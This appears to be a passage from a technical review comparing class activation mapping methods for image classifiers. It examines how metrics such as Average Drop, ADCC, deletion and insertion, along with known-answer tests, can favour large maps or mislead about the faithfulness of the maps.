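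The table shows results on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The classifier was a linear layer trained on top of CLIP's vision transformer image encoder. Relative drop is the fall in the target class's probability after masking the top 5 percent of pixels, minus the fall for the most similar class.

| Method | Energy inside the box (higher is better) | Relative drop (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
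|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.582 | 0.101 | 0.024 |
| Grad-CAM with comparison | 0.629 | 0.112 | 0.024 |
| Score-CAM | 0.670 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Score-CAM with comparison | 0.683 | 0.098 | 0.029 |

The comparison improves Score-CAM's localization by 0.013, and by 0.010 on a collection of car photographs, from 0.565 to 0.575. Grad-CAM gains more on the birds. Replacing CLIP's encoder with DINOv2 gave Score-CAM gains of similar size in most cases, but on a collection of 525 bird species its relative drop at 5 percent fell from 0.042 to 0.036.

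None of the three scores directly measures whether the map marks the distinguishing detail. The box surrounds the whole bird, so a better energy score means less heat on the background, which Zhang, Gu and colleagues also observed in their pictures. Relative drop rewards what the method optimizes, a point they make about the version that compares the target with the second-ranked class. The deletion score, which involves only the target class, hardly changed. They reasonably argue that deletion is the wrong test for small details, but without it, the evidence that the maps find the right detail is mostly example images. They also report that the method can fail when the classifier is wrong and may produce the ordinary map when no other class resembles the target.

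### How much of an advantage comes from the class

If class information helps a map score well, tests that compare class-specific methods with class-agnostic ones are uneven. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, estimated the size of this effect on breast MRI scans. Their model, a vision transformer, classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, with 57 percent accuracy on 116 test samples. They removed class information from each gradient-based method by averaging its maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients instead of a ReLU. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better and a random ranking scored 0.512.

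| Method | Class-specific | Averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR (L1 version) | 0.445 | 0.444 |

Without class information, Grad-CAM lost about four fifths of its advantage over the random ranking. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, lost about two fifths, and the other methods hardly changed. A map of the last layer's attention, which uses no class score, scored 0.407. This was worse than the two best class-specific methods but better than the class-averaged Grad-CAM.

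Poolpol and colleagues conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from having access to the class, rather than from how they compute the map. The experiment cannot fully isolate this effect, because absolute gradients also discard the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. It covers one model and one task, and includes none of the three gradient-free methods.

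Even so, it suggests that a fairer test of Eigen-CAM would compare it with a class-averaged Grad-CAM as well as the ordinary one. If Eigen-CAM did worse than the ordinary version but matched the averaged one, the gap would be explained by Eigen-CAM not using a class score. The result would probably also depend on the images. In a photograph with one dominant object, most of the evidence for any likely class lies in the same place, which may be why Eigen-CAM came so close to Grad-CAM in Karmani and colleagues' ROAD test on VGG-16.

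## Comparisons by masking and deletion scores

When used as a mask, a heatmap that is bright over much of the image hides less of the image than a narrow one does. Some masking and deletion scores therefore depend on a map's size as well as its accuracy. Score-CAM does very well on several of these scores, but it also tends to produce large maps, and it sets its weights by a procedure that resembles one of the tests.

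### Six networks and 50,000 images

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues wrote *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* partly because earlier comparisons covered few networks and used randomly chosen sets of images that others could not reproduce. They tested six networks (VGG-16, three ResNets and two ResNeXts) on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. At that scale, Score-CAM needs about 100 million masked passes for ResNet-50 alone, which helps explain why other studies often use only 2,000 images.

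The table gives Average Drop (lower is better) and Average Increase (higher is better) for Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method. The tests did not include Ablation-CAM or Eigen-CAM.

| Network | Drop, Grad-CAM | Drop, Score-CAM | Drop, Fake-CAM | Increase, Grad-CAM | Increase, Score-CAM | Increase, Fake-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.42 | 26.13 | 0.15 | 5.92 | 24.75 | 45.51 |
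| ResNet-18 | 42.90 | 12.81 | 0.24 | 16.63 | 40.41 | 45.37 |
| ResNet-50 | 32.99 | 8.61 | 0.38 | 24.27 | 46.00 | 47.54 |
| ResNet-101 | 29.38 | 7.20 | 0.36 | 29.35 | 47.93 | 43.98 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.06 | 7.20 | 0.34 | 29.42 | 45.70 | 46.70 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 24.12 | 5.37 | 0.26 | 36.37 | 47.70 | 42.43 |

Score-CAM beats Grad-CAM on every network. Its Average Drop is 61 to 78 percent lower than Grad-CAM's, while in the tests by Wang and colleagues it was about a third lower.

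### Fake-CAM

Fake-CAM's heatmap is 1 everywhere except at the top-left pixel, where it is 0. Multiplying a photograph by this map changes only that pixel, so the network's confidence hardly changes and the Average Drop is close to zero. The map contains no information about the network, but it scores better than every real method on this metric.

A map that changes only one pixel also has a high Average Increase. The change shifts the confidence slightly, and should raise it about as often as it lowers it. Average Increase counts every rise, however small, so any map that barely alters the image should score a little under 50 percent. Score-CAM's 46.00 on ResNet-50 is therefore hard to interpret, because its maps may be removing distracting background or leaving most images nearly intact.

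Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on both Average Drop and Average Increase for all six networks. Their table supports this for Average Drop, but Score-CAM has a higher Average Increase than Fake-CAM on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101.

### ADCC

To replace these scores, Poppi and colleagues propose Average DCC, or ADCC, which combines Average Drop with two new measures.

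Coherency measures whether a method produces the same heatmap again after the image is masked with the first one. The score is the correlation between the two heatmaps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Complexity is defined as the sum of the heatmap's values, but Fake-CAM's complexity of 100 percent implies that the sum is also divided by the number of pixels. Complexity is then the heatmap's average value, and lower is better.

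ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three, with each turned so that higher is better and expressed as a fraction:

ADCC = 3 / ( 1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop) )

For Score-CAM on VGG-16, the three terms of ADCC are 0.938, 0.797 and 0.739, and their harmonic mean is 0.817, published as 81.66 percent. A harmonic mean is close to zero when any of its terms is close to zero. Fake-CAM's map has one dark pixel among 50,176, so its second term is about 0.00002 and its ADCC is 0.006 percent, which rounds to the 0.01 that Poppi and colleagues report.

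| Network | Coherency, Grad-CAM | Coherency, Score-CAM | Complexity, Grad-CAM | Complexity, Score-CAM | ADCC, Grad-CAM | ADCC, Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.20 | 93.83 | 15.65 | 20.27 | 53.52 | 81.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 81.03 | 98.35 | 23.04 | 41.78 | 69.98 | 77.30 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.80 | 98.12 | 22.24 | 42.05 | 75.27 | 78.14 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.97 | 98.37 | 22.51 | 42.04 | 76.40 | 78.55 |
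| ResNeXt-50 | 82.72 | 98.00 | 25.57 | 46.86 | 76.09 | 75.38 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 82.94 | 97.03 | 25.45 | 46.83 | 77.62 | 75.60 |

Score-CAM ranks first on VGG-16 and the three ResNets, and Grad-CAM ranks first on the two ResNeXts. On ResNeXt-101, the terms are 0.829, 0.746 and 0.759 for Grad-CAM, which are fairly even, and 0.970, 0.532 and 0.946 for Score-CAM. Score-CAM does better on coherency and Average Drop, but its maps are almost twice as bright, which lowers its middle term enough to put it behind Grad-CAM overall.

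The gap between the methods is now much smaller. On the four deepest networks they differ by less than three points, and which method does better depends on the network. Score-CAM still has a large advantage only on VGG-16 (28 points) and ResNet-18 (seven points).

ADCC rules out Fake-CAM, but a method that ignores the network could still score well. If it always returned the same soft spot in the middle of the picture, its coherency would be perfect, because the second map would equal the first. If the spot had an average brightness of 0.4 and the network kept 90 percent of its confidence on the masked image, the method's ADCC would be 79.4 percent, better than Score-CAM's 78.14 on ResNet-50. Many ImageNet photographs have their subject near the middle, so a score like that seems attainable.

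Complexity also lowers the ADCC of a map that correctly marks a large object. For one photograph of a plate of carbonara, every method had an Average Drop of zero and similar coherency, and Grad-CAM got the best ADCC because its map had the lowest complexity. If the network recognized the dish from the whole plate, the smallest map would be the least accurate.

### The effect of map size

Score-CAM's maps on ResNet-50 have a complexity of 42.05, compared with 22.24 for Grad-CAM's. The two-channel network's linear head, with score y = m_1 + 5·m_2 = 8, shows how much this difference can matter. As for Score-CAM's masks, we assume that each cell responds only to its own quarter of the image and weakens as that quarter is dimmed, and we use y in place of the confidence.

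Grad-CAM's map, [2, 1; 0, 5], divides the score correctly among the cells. Rescaling it to a peak of 1 gives [0.4, 0.2; 0, 1]. Masking the image with the rescaled map lowers m_1 from 3 to 1 and leaves m_2 at 1, so the score falls from 8 to 6, a drop of 25 percent.

Score-CAM with raw scores as weights gives [20, 10; 0, 20], or [1, 0.5; 0, 1] after rescaling. This map gives the top row too much heat but also dims it less, so m_1 falls only to 2.5 and the score to 7.5. The drop is 6 percent, a quarter of Grad-CAM's, although the map is less accurate. The smaller drop comes from the map's brightness rather than from the method itself. With a softmax across channels, Score-CAM's map is narrower and its drop is 32 percent.

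We can also brighten Grad-CAM's map without changing the order of its cells. The map [0.8, 0.6; 0, 1] has a drop of 10 percent instead of 25. Its deletion and insertion scores don't change, because they depend only on that order.

Grad-CAM++ did better than Grad-CAM in its own paper, which Desai and Ramaswamy attribute to its larger maps. In their equal-area test on VGG-16, Grad-CAM did better. The table shows their figures alongside those from tests that multiply the image by the whole map. It includes two later tests, by Cai and by Dekdegue and colleagues.

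| Average Drop on VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Desai and Ramaswamy, top 30% of pixels | 43.36 | 60.01 |
| Desai and Ramaswamy, top 50% of pixels | 40.28 | 53.29 |
| Poppi and colleagues, whole map | 66.42 | 32.88 |
| Cai, whole map | 22.67 | 22.44 |
| Dekdegue and colleagues, whole map | 16.88 | 21.10 |

Grad-CAM++ is 13 to 17 points worse than Grad-CAM when the two maps reveal equal areas. It is 34 points better in the test by Poppi and colleagues, where its complexity is 26.33 and Grad-CAM's is 15.65. In the test by Cai, the two methods have similar complexity (31.90 and 30.06) and nearly the same Average Drop. These results would be expected if map size drives much of the difference.

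The equal-area result does not hold on AlexNet, where Grad-CAM++ was slightly better than Grad-CAM. At 30 percent of the pixels, the drop was 79.34 percent for Grad-CAM++ and 81.32 percent for Grad-CAM. Ablation-CAM beat Grad-CAM++ on both AlexNet and VGG-16 at every size that Desai and Ramaswamy tried. On VGG-16 at 20 percent of the pixels, its drop was 41.52 percent, compared with 61.33 percent for Grad-CAM++.

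They did not run Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 because they considered it equivalent to Grad-CAM for networks without fully connected layers. However, Poppi and colleagues found different Average Drops for the two methods, 12.82 and 32.99. The methods probably differ because Grad-CAM++ uses only positive derivatives. If pooling and one linear layer follow the target layer, every derivative in a channel has the sign of its classifier weight, so Grad-CAM++ discards the channels with negative weights, whereas Grad-CAM subtracts them.

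Leaving out the subtraction should generally produce larger maps, and Score-CAM largely leaves it out too, since its weights are rarely or never negative. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM keeps the subtraction and its maps on ResNet-50 were almost as complex as those of Grad-CAM++ in Cai's tests (38.42 against 41.16).

Size explains less of Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM++. Score-CAM's maps had lower complexity on five of the six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested, and a lower Average Drop on all six. On ResNet-50, Score-CAM had a complexity of 42.05 and a drop of 8.61, compared with 43.99 and 12.82 for Grad-CAM++. At roughly equal brightness, Score-CAM highlighted regions that better preserved the network's confidence. Whether this makes Score-CAM more faithful depends on how it selects those regions.

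### Is Average Drop a fair test of Score-CAM?

Average Drop uses nearly the same procedure as Score-CAM's channel weighting, but the mask is the finished heatmap instead of a single channel's feature map. This gives Score-CAM an advantage that has little to do with how the network processes the full image.

A simplified case makes the advantage explicit. Suppose that the score of a weighted sum of masks equals the weighted sum of their scores S_k, and that the heatmap is such a sum, with K masks H_k and weights that add up to 1. Then

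score of the image masked by Σ_k α_k · H_k = Σ_k α_k · S_k

With equal weights, the masked image gets the average of the S_k. With weights proportional to the scores themselves, it gets

Σ_k S_k² / Σ_k S_k

which is never lower than the average as long as no S_k is negative. For the two masks of the small network, with scores of 2.5 and 5, equal weights give 3.75 and Score-CAM's weights give 4.17. In this setting, Score-CAM's weights can only help on Average Drop. Gradient weights come with no such guarantee. Real networks do not add up scores so neatly, and Score-CAM sums the original feature maps and not the masks, so in practice this is a tendency and not a rule.

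A region can preserve the score even if the network did not rely on it. For example, the linear head does not use the extra channel [6, 6; 0, 6], but Score-CAM, with a softmax over logits, gives that channel 95 percent of the weight. The resulting heatmap is nearly uniform over the three active cells, and masking the image with it lowers the score by only 1 percent, compared with 25 percent for Grad-CAM's exact map.

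Score-CAM can reasonably be defended if the question is which part of the picture is enough to produce the class. The way to answer that question is to show the network parts of the picture, so it is not a flaw that the method and the test both do this. But people usually want a heatmap to show what the network used in the original image, and for that question a test that differs from the method's own procedure is more informative.

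Of the common tests, deletion differs most from Score-CAM's own procedure, because it hides the regions that the map ranks highest, whereas Score-CAM tests the network with only those regions visible. Insertion is closer to Score-CAM, since it also shows the network a highlighted region with the rest missing. Neither test is affected by how bright the map is. Poppi and colleagues report these results, where lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

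| Network | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, Grad-CAM++ | Deletion, Score-CAM | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, Grad-CAM++ | Insertion, Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 11.12 | 8.82 | 9.52 | 19.56 | 36.60 | 47.00 |
| ResNet-18 | 13.43 | 12.30 | 10.76 | 41.47 | 44.80 | 46.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.49 | 14.10 | 13.33 | 48.48 | 53.51 | 54.16 |
| ResNet-101 | 18.66 | 14.99 | 14.63 | 47.47 | 56.65 | 59.57 |
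| ResNeXt-50 | 20.73 | 17.07 | 15.59 | 50.30 | 56.05 | 57.92 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 20.47 | 17.63 | 17.30 | 61.04 | 62.90 | 63.61 |

Score-CAM beats Grad-CAM on both scores for all six networks, so circularity and map size cannot account for its whole lead. They probably account for a good part of it, because Score-CAM's deletion score is only 14 to 25 percent lower than Grad-CAM's, while its Average Drop is 61 to 78 percent lower.

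Score-CAM leads Grad-CAM++, which uses gradients as Grad-CAM does, by at most 1.5 points on deletion, and it is behind on VGG-16. A smoothed version of Grad-CAM++ beat Score-CAM on deletion for ResNet-101 (14.32 against 14.63) and on insertion for ResNeXt-101 (64.16 against 63.61). If Grad-CAM's main weakness were its reliance on gradients, one would expect a clearer gap between Score-CAM and these two methods.

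Grad-CAM's insertion score on VGG-16 is also odd. It is 19.56, far below Fake-CAM's 35.70, although Grad-CAM beat Fake-CAM by 6 to 14 points on the other five networks. Fake-CAM's map ranks almost all pixels equally, so the test must add them in an arbitrary order. Something about VGG-16, or about how Poppi and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to it, made Grad-CAM's ranking worse on this test than adding pixels in an arbitrary order. On deletion, Grad-CAM did much better than Fake-CAM, which scored 32.87.

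### ShapleyCAM and the choice of target layer

Later work suggests that this result was due more to the set-up than to Grad-CAM itself. Cai tested gradient methods on the full validation set with 12 networks, including VGG-16, four ResNets and four sizes of the Swin Transformer. Cai excluded all gradient-free methods, including the three discussed here, because of their running time, noting that Score-CAM needs more than 32 hours for ResNet-50 on these images, while Grad-CAM needs 30 minutes.

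The tests also included a baseline called RandomCAM, which draws each channel weight at random between −1 and 1. On VGG-16, RandomCAM had an Average Drop of 72.39 and an ADCC of 46.40, while Grad-CAM had 22.67 and 78.14. Poppi and colleagues had measured 66.42 and 53.52 for Grad-CAM, not far from RandomCAM's scores.

The target layer may be part of the reason. Cai points out that the last convolution is not the layer just before the final pooling, because a ReLU, and often a normalization layer, comes between them. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ had an Average Drop of 22.44 with feature maps taken after the ReLU and 67.26 with maps taken directly from the convolution. XGrad-CAM, the gradient method of Fu and colleagues, scored 20.42 and 77.24, and the second score is worse than that of random weights at the same layer.

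Poppi and colleagues say that they used the last convolutional layer, and their XGrad-CAM result of 73.84 fits the convolution's direct output. Their Grad-CAM++ result of 32.88 fits neither layer well. Cai also derived the maps from a different score, so the layer is unlikely to be the only difference.

Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, tries to improve on the gradient by taking account of how it changes. It corrects each derivative with second derivatives before averaging:

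α_k = average over the grid of [ U′ − ½ · (H · A) ]_k

U is the score, U′ is its gradient, A is the activations of the whole target layer, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The score is the logit plus the logarithm of the class probability, which keeps the map from vanishing when the network is very confident. Computing H · A requires only one extra backward pass.

The correction changes the scores little. On VGG-16, ShapleyCAM's ADCC was 78.25, against 78.14 for Grad-CAM, and on ResNet-50 it was 78.77 against 78.64. The Average Drops differed by 0.01. This is not surprising for networks made of convolutions and ReLUs, because their logits are piecewise linear. The second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, and only the logarithm of the probability adds curvature. On the capped head, the slope and curvature are both zero above the cap, so the correction to the logit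 is also zero.

Cai also uses Average Drop in Deletion, which masks the image with 1 minus the heatmap and measures how far the confidence falls. A higher value is better. Fake-CAM would do almost perfectly on this score as well as on Average Drop, because its inverted map would erase all but one pixel. Both scores favour large maps. Cai acknowledges that such scores can mislead, and warns that some methods with good scores, including Grad-CAM++, mainly highlight the foreground of the picture whatever the target class.

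For the Swin Transformers, most methods, including Grad-CAM, did no better than RandomCAM on the main scores after the target layer was moved to an earlier normalization layer in the last block.

### Fusion-CAM and a smaller gap on VGG-16

Dekdegue and colleagues compared Score-CAM with Grad-CAM, but not with Ablation-CAM or Eigen-CAM. They used 2,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, with ResNet-50 as their main network. Their Average Drops on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 differ a good deal from the earlier ones.

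| Test | Images | VGG-16, Grad-CAM | VGG-16, Score-CAM | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | ResNet-50, Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poppi and colleagues | 50,000 | 66.42 | 26.13 | 32.99 | 8.61 |
| Cai | 50,000 | 22.67 | not tested | 13.84 | not tested |
| Dekdegue and colleagues | 2,000 | 16.88 | 16.00 | 26.32 | 20.13 |

Score-CAM's advantage on VGG-16 is 40 points in one study and less than one point in another, a difference too large to be due to chance in the choice of 2,000 images. The pattern also doesn't fit the saturation objection, which predicts a larger advantage on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. In the newer test, the advantage is larger on ResNet-50. The 40-point advantage fits the prediction, but it depends on the suspect Grad-CAM maps.

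On MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, Dekdegue and colleagues found a much bigger gap, 47.98 against 30.95. This result may be less reliable, because they seem to have used about 100 images rather than 2,000. Every Average Increase they list for MobileNet on ImageNet is a whole number of percent, which would be unlikely with 2,000 images.

Their deletion and insertion scores for ResNet-50 bear directly on the circularity argument. The table also includes Fusion-CAM, the method they propose.

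| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Average Drop | Average Increase | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32 | 30.15 | 61.19 | 18.23 |
| XGrad-CAM | 22.53 | 29.15 | 64.48 | 18.30 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13 | 32.85 | 64.90 | 21.13 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25 | 42.25 | 67.12 | 19.26 |

Score-CAM beats Grad-CAM on the three scores computed by showing the network the regions the map highlights, but loses on deletion, which is computed by hiding those regions. This would be expected if Score-CAM's weights suit tests that show the highlighted regions. XGrad-CAM, which weights the derivatives by activation before averaging, nearly matches Score-CAM on insertion, does better on deletion, and requires only one backward pass.

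On the study's other five image collections, however, Score-CAM has the better deletion score. These are PASCAL VOC 2007 and four sets of leaf photographs. The difference is large on PlantVillage, at 47.17 against 65.95. Score-CAM also leads on insertion minus deletion for all six collections, although on ImageNet only by 43.77 to 42.96.

On ImageNet the deletion result also conflicts with that of Poppi and colleagues, who used the same architecture. They found 17.49 for Grad-CAM, close to the other study's 18.23, but 13.33 for Score-CAM, compared with 21.13 in the other study. The disagreement may come from how each group ran Score-CAM, since several methods of computing its weights are in use.

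Fusion-CAM also illustrates what Average Drop measures. It sets the lowest 10 percent of the Grad-CAM map to zero and combines the rest with a Score-CAM map. Each map's weight is the rise in the class score, relative to a black image, when that map masks the photograph. Fusion-CAM scores the combined map in the same way and then merges it with the Score-CAM map pixel by pixel. Where the two values agree, it takes the larger one, and where they disagree, it moves toward their average.

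The method thus applies Score-CAM's weighting rule a second time, to whole maps instead of channels, and its merging step favors brighter pixels. Its Average Drop is half of Grad-CAM's, but its deletion score is slightly worse, at 19.26 against 18.23.

Dekdegue and colleagues also added the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps without weights or filtering. The sum had an Average Drop of 17.96, better than either map alone. A larger visible area could explain the gain, since a sum of two maps usually highlights more of the image than either one, but they do not report the size of the maps. Weighting the maps by their scores reduced the drop to 15.26, and the final merging step and filtering together reduced it to 13.25.

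### Gaps in the comparisons

The wide-ranging tests leave two of the three gradient-free methods almost untouched.

| Study | Networks | Score-CAM | Ablation-CAM | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poppi and colleagues | 6 | yes | no | no |
| Cai | 12 | no | no | no |
| Dekdegue and colleagues | 3 | yes | no | no |

The computation required may explain why Ablation-CAM was left out in some cases, but not why Eigen-CAM was, since Eigen-CAM needs about as little computation as Grad-CAM. Cai compared only gradient methods, and the other two studies focused on methods that produce a different map for each class.

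Eshghi and colleagues do not fill these gaps, since their review contains no new measurements. They reproduce comparisons from the papers they cover and deliberately keep each one within its original protocol. One, from the paper on LIFT-CAM, compares methods on ImageNet by energy score, the share of a map's heat inside the object's box. LIFT-CAM, which approximates Shapley values for the channels in a single backward pass, did best, and Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM both did better than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. However, the energy score measures localization, so these results are only weak evidence of faithfulness.

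The Poly-CAM paper also compares methods on VGG-16, using insertion and deletion scores. Eshghi and colleagues conclude from this comparison that newer methods do not necessarily improve both scores. The review does not compare Eigen-CAM's faithfulness with that of other methods.

They recommend that every future paper state the network and target layer, the score being explained, the normalization and thresholds, the number of forward and backward passes, and any outside information used. The disagreement over Grad-CAM on VGG-16 is a good reason to state the first two. Reporting the complexity of each map, or better, comparing maps at equal area as in the Ablation-CAM paper, would also be useful. Without this, a reader cannot tell whether a low Average Drop comes from a better choice of pixels or from keeping more of them.

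## Tests in which the right answer is known

On an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which pixels the network used, so masking and deletion tests can only compare a heatmap with how the network's output changes when parts of the image are altered. Researchers have therefore built networks that cannot use some region of the image, so they know in advance that any heat there is a mistake. They have also made images in which only one region reveals the class. A simpler check is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and see whether the heatmap changes.

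### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet. Its last convolutional layer outputs 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, which feed directly into the first fully connected layer. They kept the weights from the bottom nine rows of the maps to that layer at zero, so only the top five rows affect the output.

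A cell in the fifth row still responds to pixels well below it, because each convolution takes in neighboring cells. Tracing these connections back to the image shows that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24 percent of the image, cannot affect the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this strip the dead zone. The network still classified images reasonably well. Its top prediction was correct 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 percent for the same network without the block.

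They then made two sets of test images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. For STACK-MIX, they put the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph above the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. The seam makes these pictures look artificial, so for STACK-GEN they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to draw one animal on top of another of the same kind. They cropped the results so that one animal lies mostly in the dead zone.

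For each image they computed the map for the predicted class, enlarged it to the size of the image and measured

μ = ‖map in the dead zone‖ / ‖whole map‖

where the norm is the square root of the summed squares. A correct map scores 0. A map with the same value everywhere would score √(54/224), or 0.49. The table gives the average scores multiplied by 100.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
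| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do slightly better than Grad-CAM, but by at most about three points, while scores vary by around ten points from image to image. Because the norm squares each value, a score of 20 means that about 4 percent of the map's squared heat lies in the dead zone. Eigen-CAM does worse than a uniform map on both sets. Opti-CAM scores 32.7 and 32.0, putting more heat in the dead zone than Grad-CAM does, even though it searches for the channel weights that give the masked image the highest score, which directly improves its Average Drop.

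The small lead may come from channels that are active only in the rows the head does not use. Removing such a channel does not change the output, so Ablation-CAM gives it a weight of zero. Grad-CAM can give it a positive weight, because the derivative in the top rows may be positive even where the channel is inactive. But XGrad-CAM, which weights derivatives by activation, also gives the channel a weight of zero, yet it scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM.

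The test is also lenient, because it penalizes heat in only some of the rows that the head ignores. There are nine such rows out of 14, but μ counts only the heat in the bottom 54 pixels, which correspond to about three and a half rows.

### One weight for the whole feature map

The errors come from the common formula, which multiplies every cell of a feature map by the same number. A convolutional filter that detects fur responds to fur anywhere in the picture. If the head relies on the fur at the top, the channel should get a high weight, but the formula also applies that weight to the fur at the bottom.

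Suppose that a network has a single channel with the feature map [8, 0; 0, 6], because there is one animal at the upper left and another at the lower right. The head reads only the top row, so the score is

y = (8 + 0)/4 = 2

The derivative of the score is 1/4 in the two upper cells and 0 in the two lower ones, so Grad-CAM gives the channel a weight of 1/8 and produces the map [1, 0; 0, 0.75]. Removing the channel lowers the score from 2 to 0, so Ablation-CAM gives it a weight of 1 and produces the map [8, 0; 0, 6]. Score-CAM and uncentred Eigen-CAM produce the same map as Ablation-CAM. After rescaling, all four methods show the second animal, in the lower right cell, at 75 percent of the peak, although it contributes nothing to the score. Any positive weight would give this picture because there is only one channel.

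A real network has many channels, so better weights can reduce the error. They can favor channels active mainly in the region the head uses, or use negative values to cancel heat elsewhere. But weights cannot separate two places where the same channels are equally active.

HiResCAM avoids the problem by multiplying each cell by its own derivative before summing over channels:

L = ReLU( Σ_k ∂y/∂A_k · A_k )

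In the example, HiResCAM gives [2, 0; 0, 0], which sums to the score. It depends entirely on gradients, so gradients do not cause the error, and leaving them out does not fix it. A gradient-free method could also pass if it scored each location separately. Recipro-CAM does this, and in the example it would give the upper-left cell 2 and the lower-right cell 0.

HiResCAM's map is blank over the bottom 61 percent of the image, even though only 24 percent is invisible to the network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues count this as a flaw. It arises because the map places heat at a cell's position, while the evidence for that cell may come from pixels further away. The other methods also place heat by cell, so they have the same inaccuracy.

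A single weight per channel is appropriate when only global average pooling and one linear layer follow the target layer, because the head then applies the same weights at every location. In an ordinary ResNet-50, a second animal at the bottom of the image raises the logit, so the map should highlight it. A single weight can be wrong for heads that treat positions differently, such as VGG's, and for target layers earlier in the network.

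Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about Grad-CAM on a small network with random weights, in which a linear layer has a separate weight for each position and ignores the bottom half. With more than 20 channels, the expected heat is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including the bottom half. This is not very surprising, because the random weights make Grad-CAM's weighted sum of channels positive about as often as negative. The ReLU removes the negative values, so the average must be positive. The experiment with the trained network is stronger evidence.

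### Separate heads for four photographs

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) introduces a similar test called DiFull. It arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid, runs each through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classifier head. The score for the photograph at the upper left therefore cannot depend on the other three. The test places another photograph of the same class at the lower right and measures the share of positive heat that falls in the correct quarter. A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1.

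The tests used VGG-19 and ResNet-152, with 2,000 maps per method, and results were similar on other convolutional networks. At the last layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. A map that divided its heat equally between the two would score only 0.5. Layer-CAM, which weights each cell separately, did not have this problem.

Occlusion, a gradient-free method that slides a patch over the image and records how the score changes, also did well on DiFull, because hiding a disconnected photograph cannot change the score. RISE, another gradient-free method, did poorly because its random masks often reveal part of the correct photograph together with part of another. Rao and colleagues did not test Eigen-CAM. They treat DiFull as a minimum requirement, since it does not test whether the heat inside the correct quarter is in the right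 place.

### Shapes on uninformative backgrounds

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used known answers to test the metrics themselves. They drew shapes on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with six classes: circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty. The color, size, angle and position of the shapes varied at random. All classes used the same set of backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the class, and the correct map was the set of pixels belonging to the shape. The networks reached about 99 percent accuracy on test images with new backgrounds.

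This answer is less certain than the one in the dead-zone test, because the shape contains all the information about the class but a network may use only part of it, such as one corner of a triangle. Domeniconi and colleagues compare each map with the correct one by cosine similarity. If the network used a tenth of the shape's pixels and the map marked exactly those, the similarity would be only 0.32.

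The experiment covered ten methods on ResNet-18, VGG-11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Five were class activation methods, including Score-CAM but not Ablation-CAM or Eigen-CAM. The other five, such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, do not combine feature maps. Each metric was judged by how closely its scores correlated with the similarity to the correct map, and Average Drop had the lowest correlation. It also came last on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds with removable parts, where the reference score measures whether a map identifies the parts that affect the output.

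The formula may have contributed to this result. Domeniconi and colleagues write Average Drop as the loss of confidence divided by the confidence for the masked image, whereas the original formula divides by the confidence for the full image. A fall from 0.80 to 0.01 then counts as 7,900 percent instead of 99 percent. If their software did the same, a few extreme images could have weakened the correlation. The result is still consistent with the earlier evidence that Average Drop favors large maps.

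The counterexample HalfCAM exposes a weakness in ADCC, the combined score that Poppi and colleagues proposed to rule out Fake-CAM. HalfCAM gives every pixel the value 0.5, except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1, which keep the map unchanged when software rescales it. On 1,000 ImageNet images, its Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

A short calculation shows why. HalfCAM's complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 if the two unusual pixels stay in the same places. If the network keeps 90 percent of its confidence when the whole image is dimmed by half, then

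ADCC = 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 0.73

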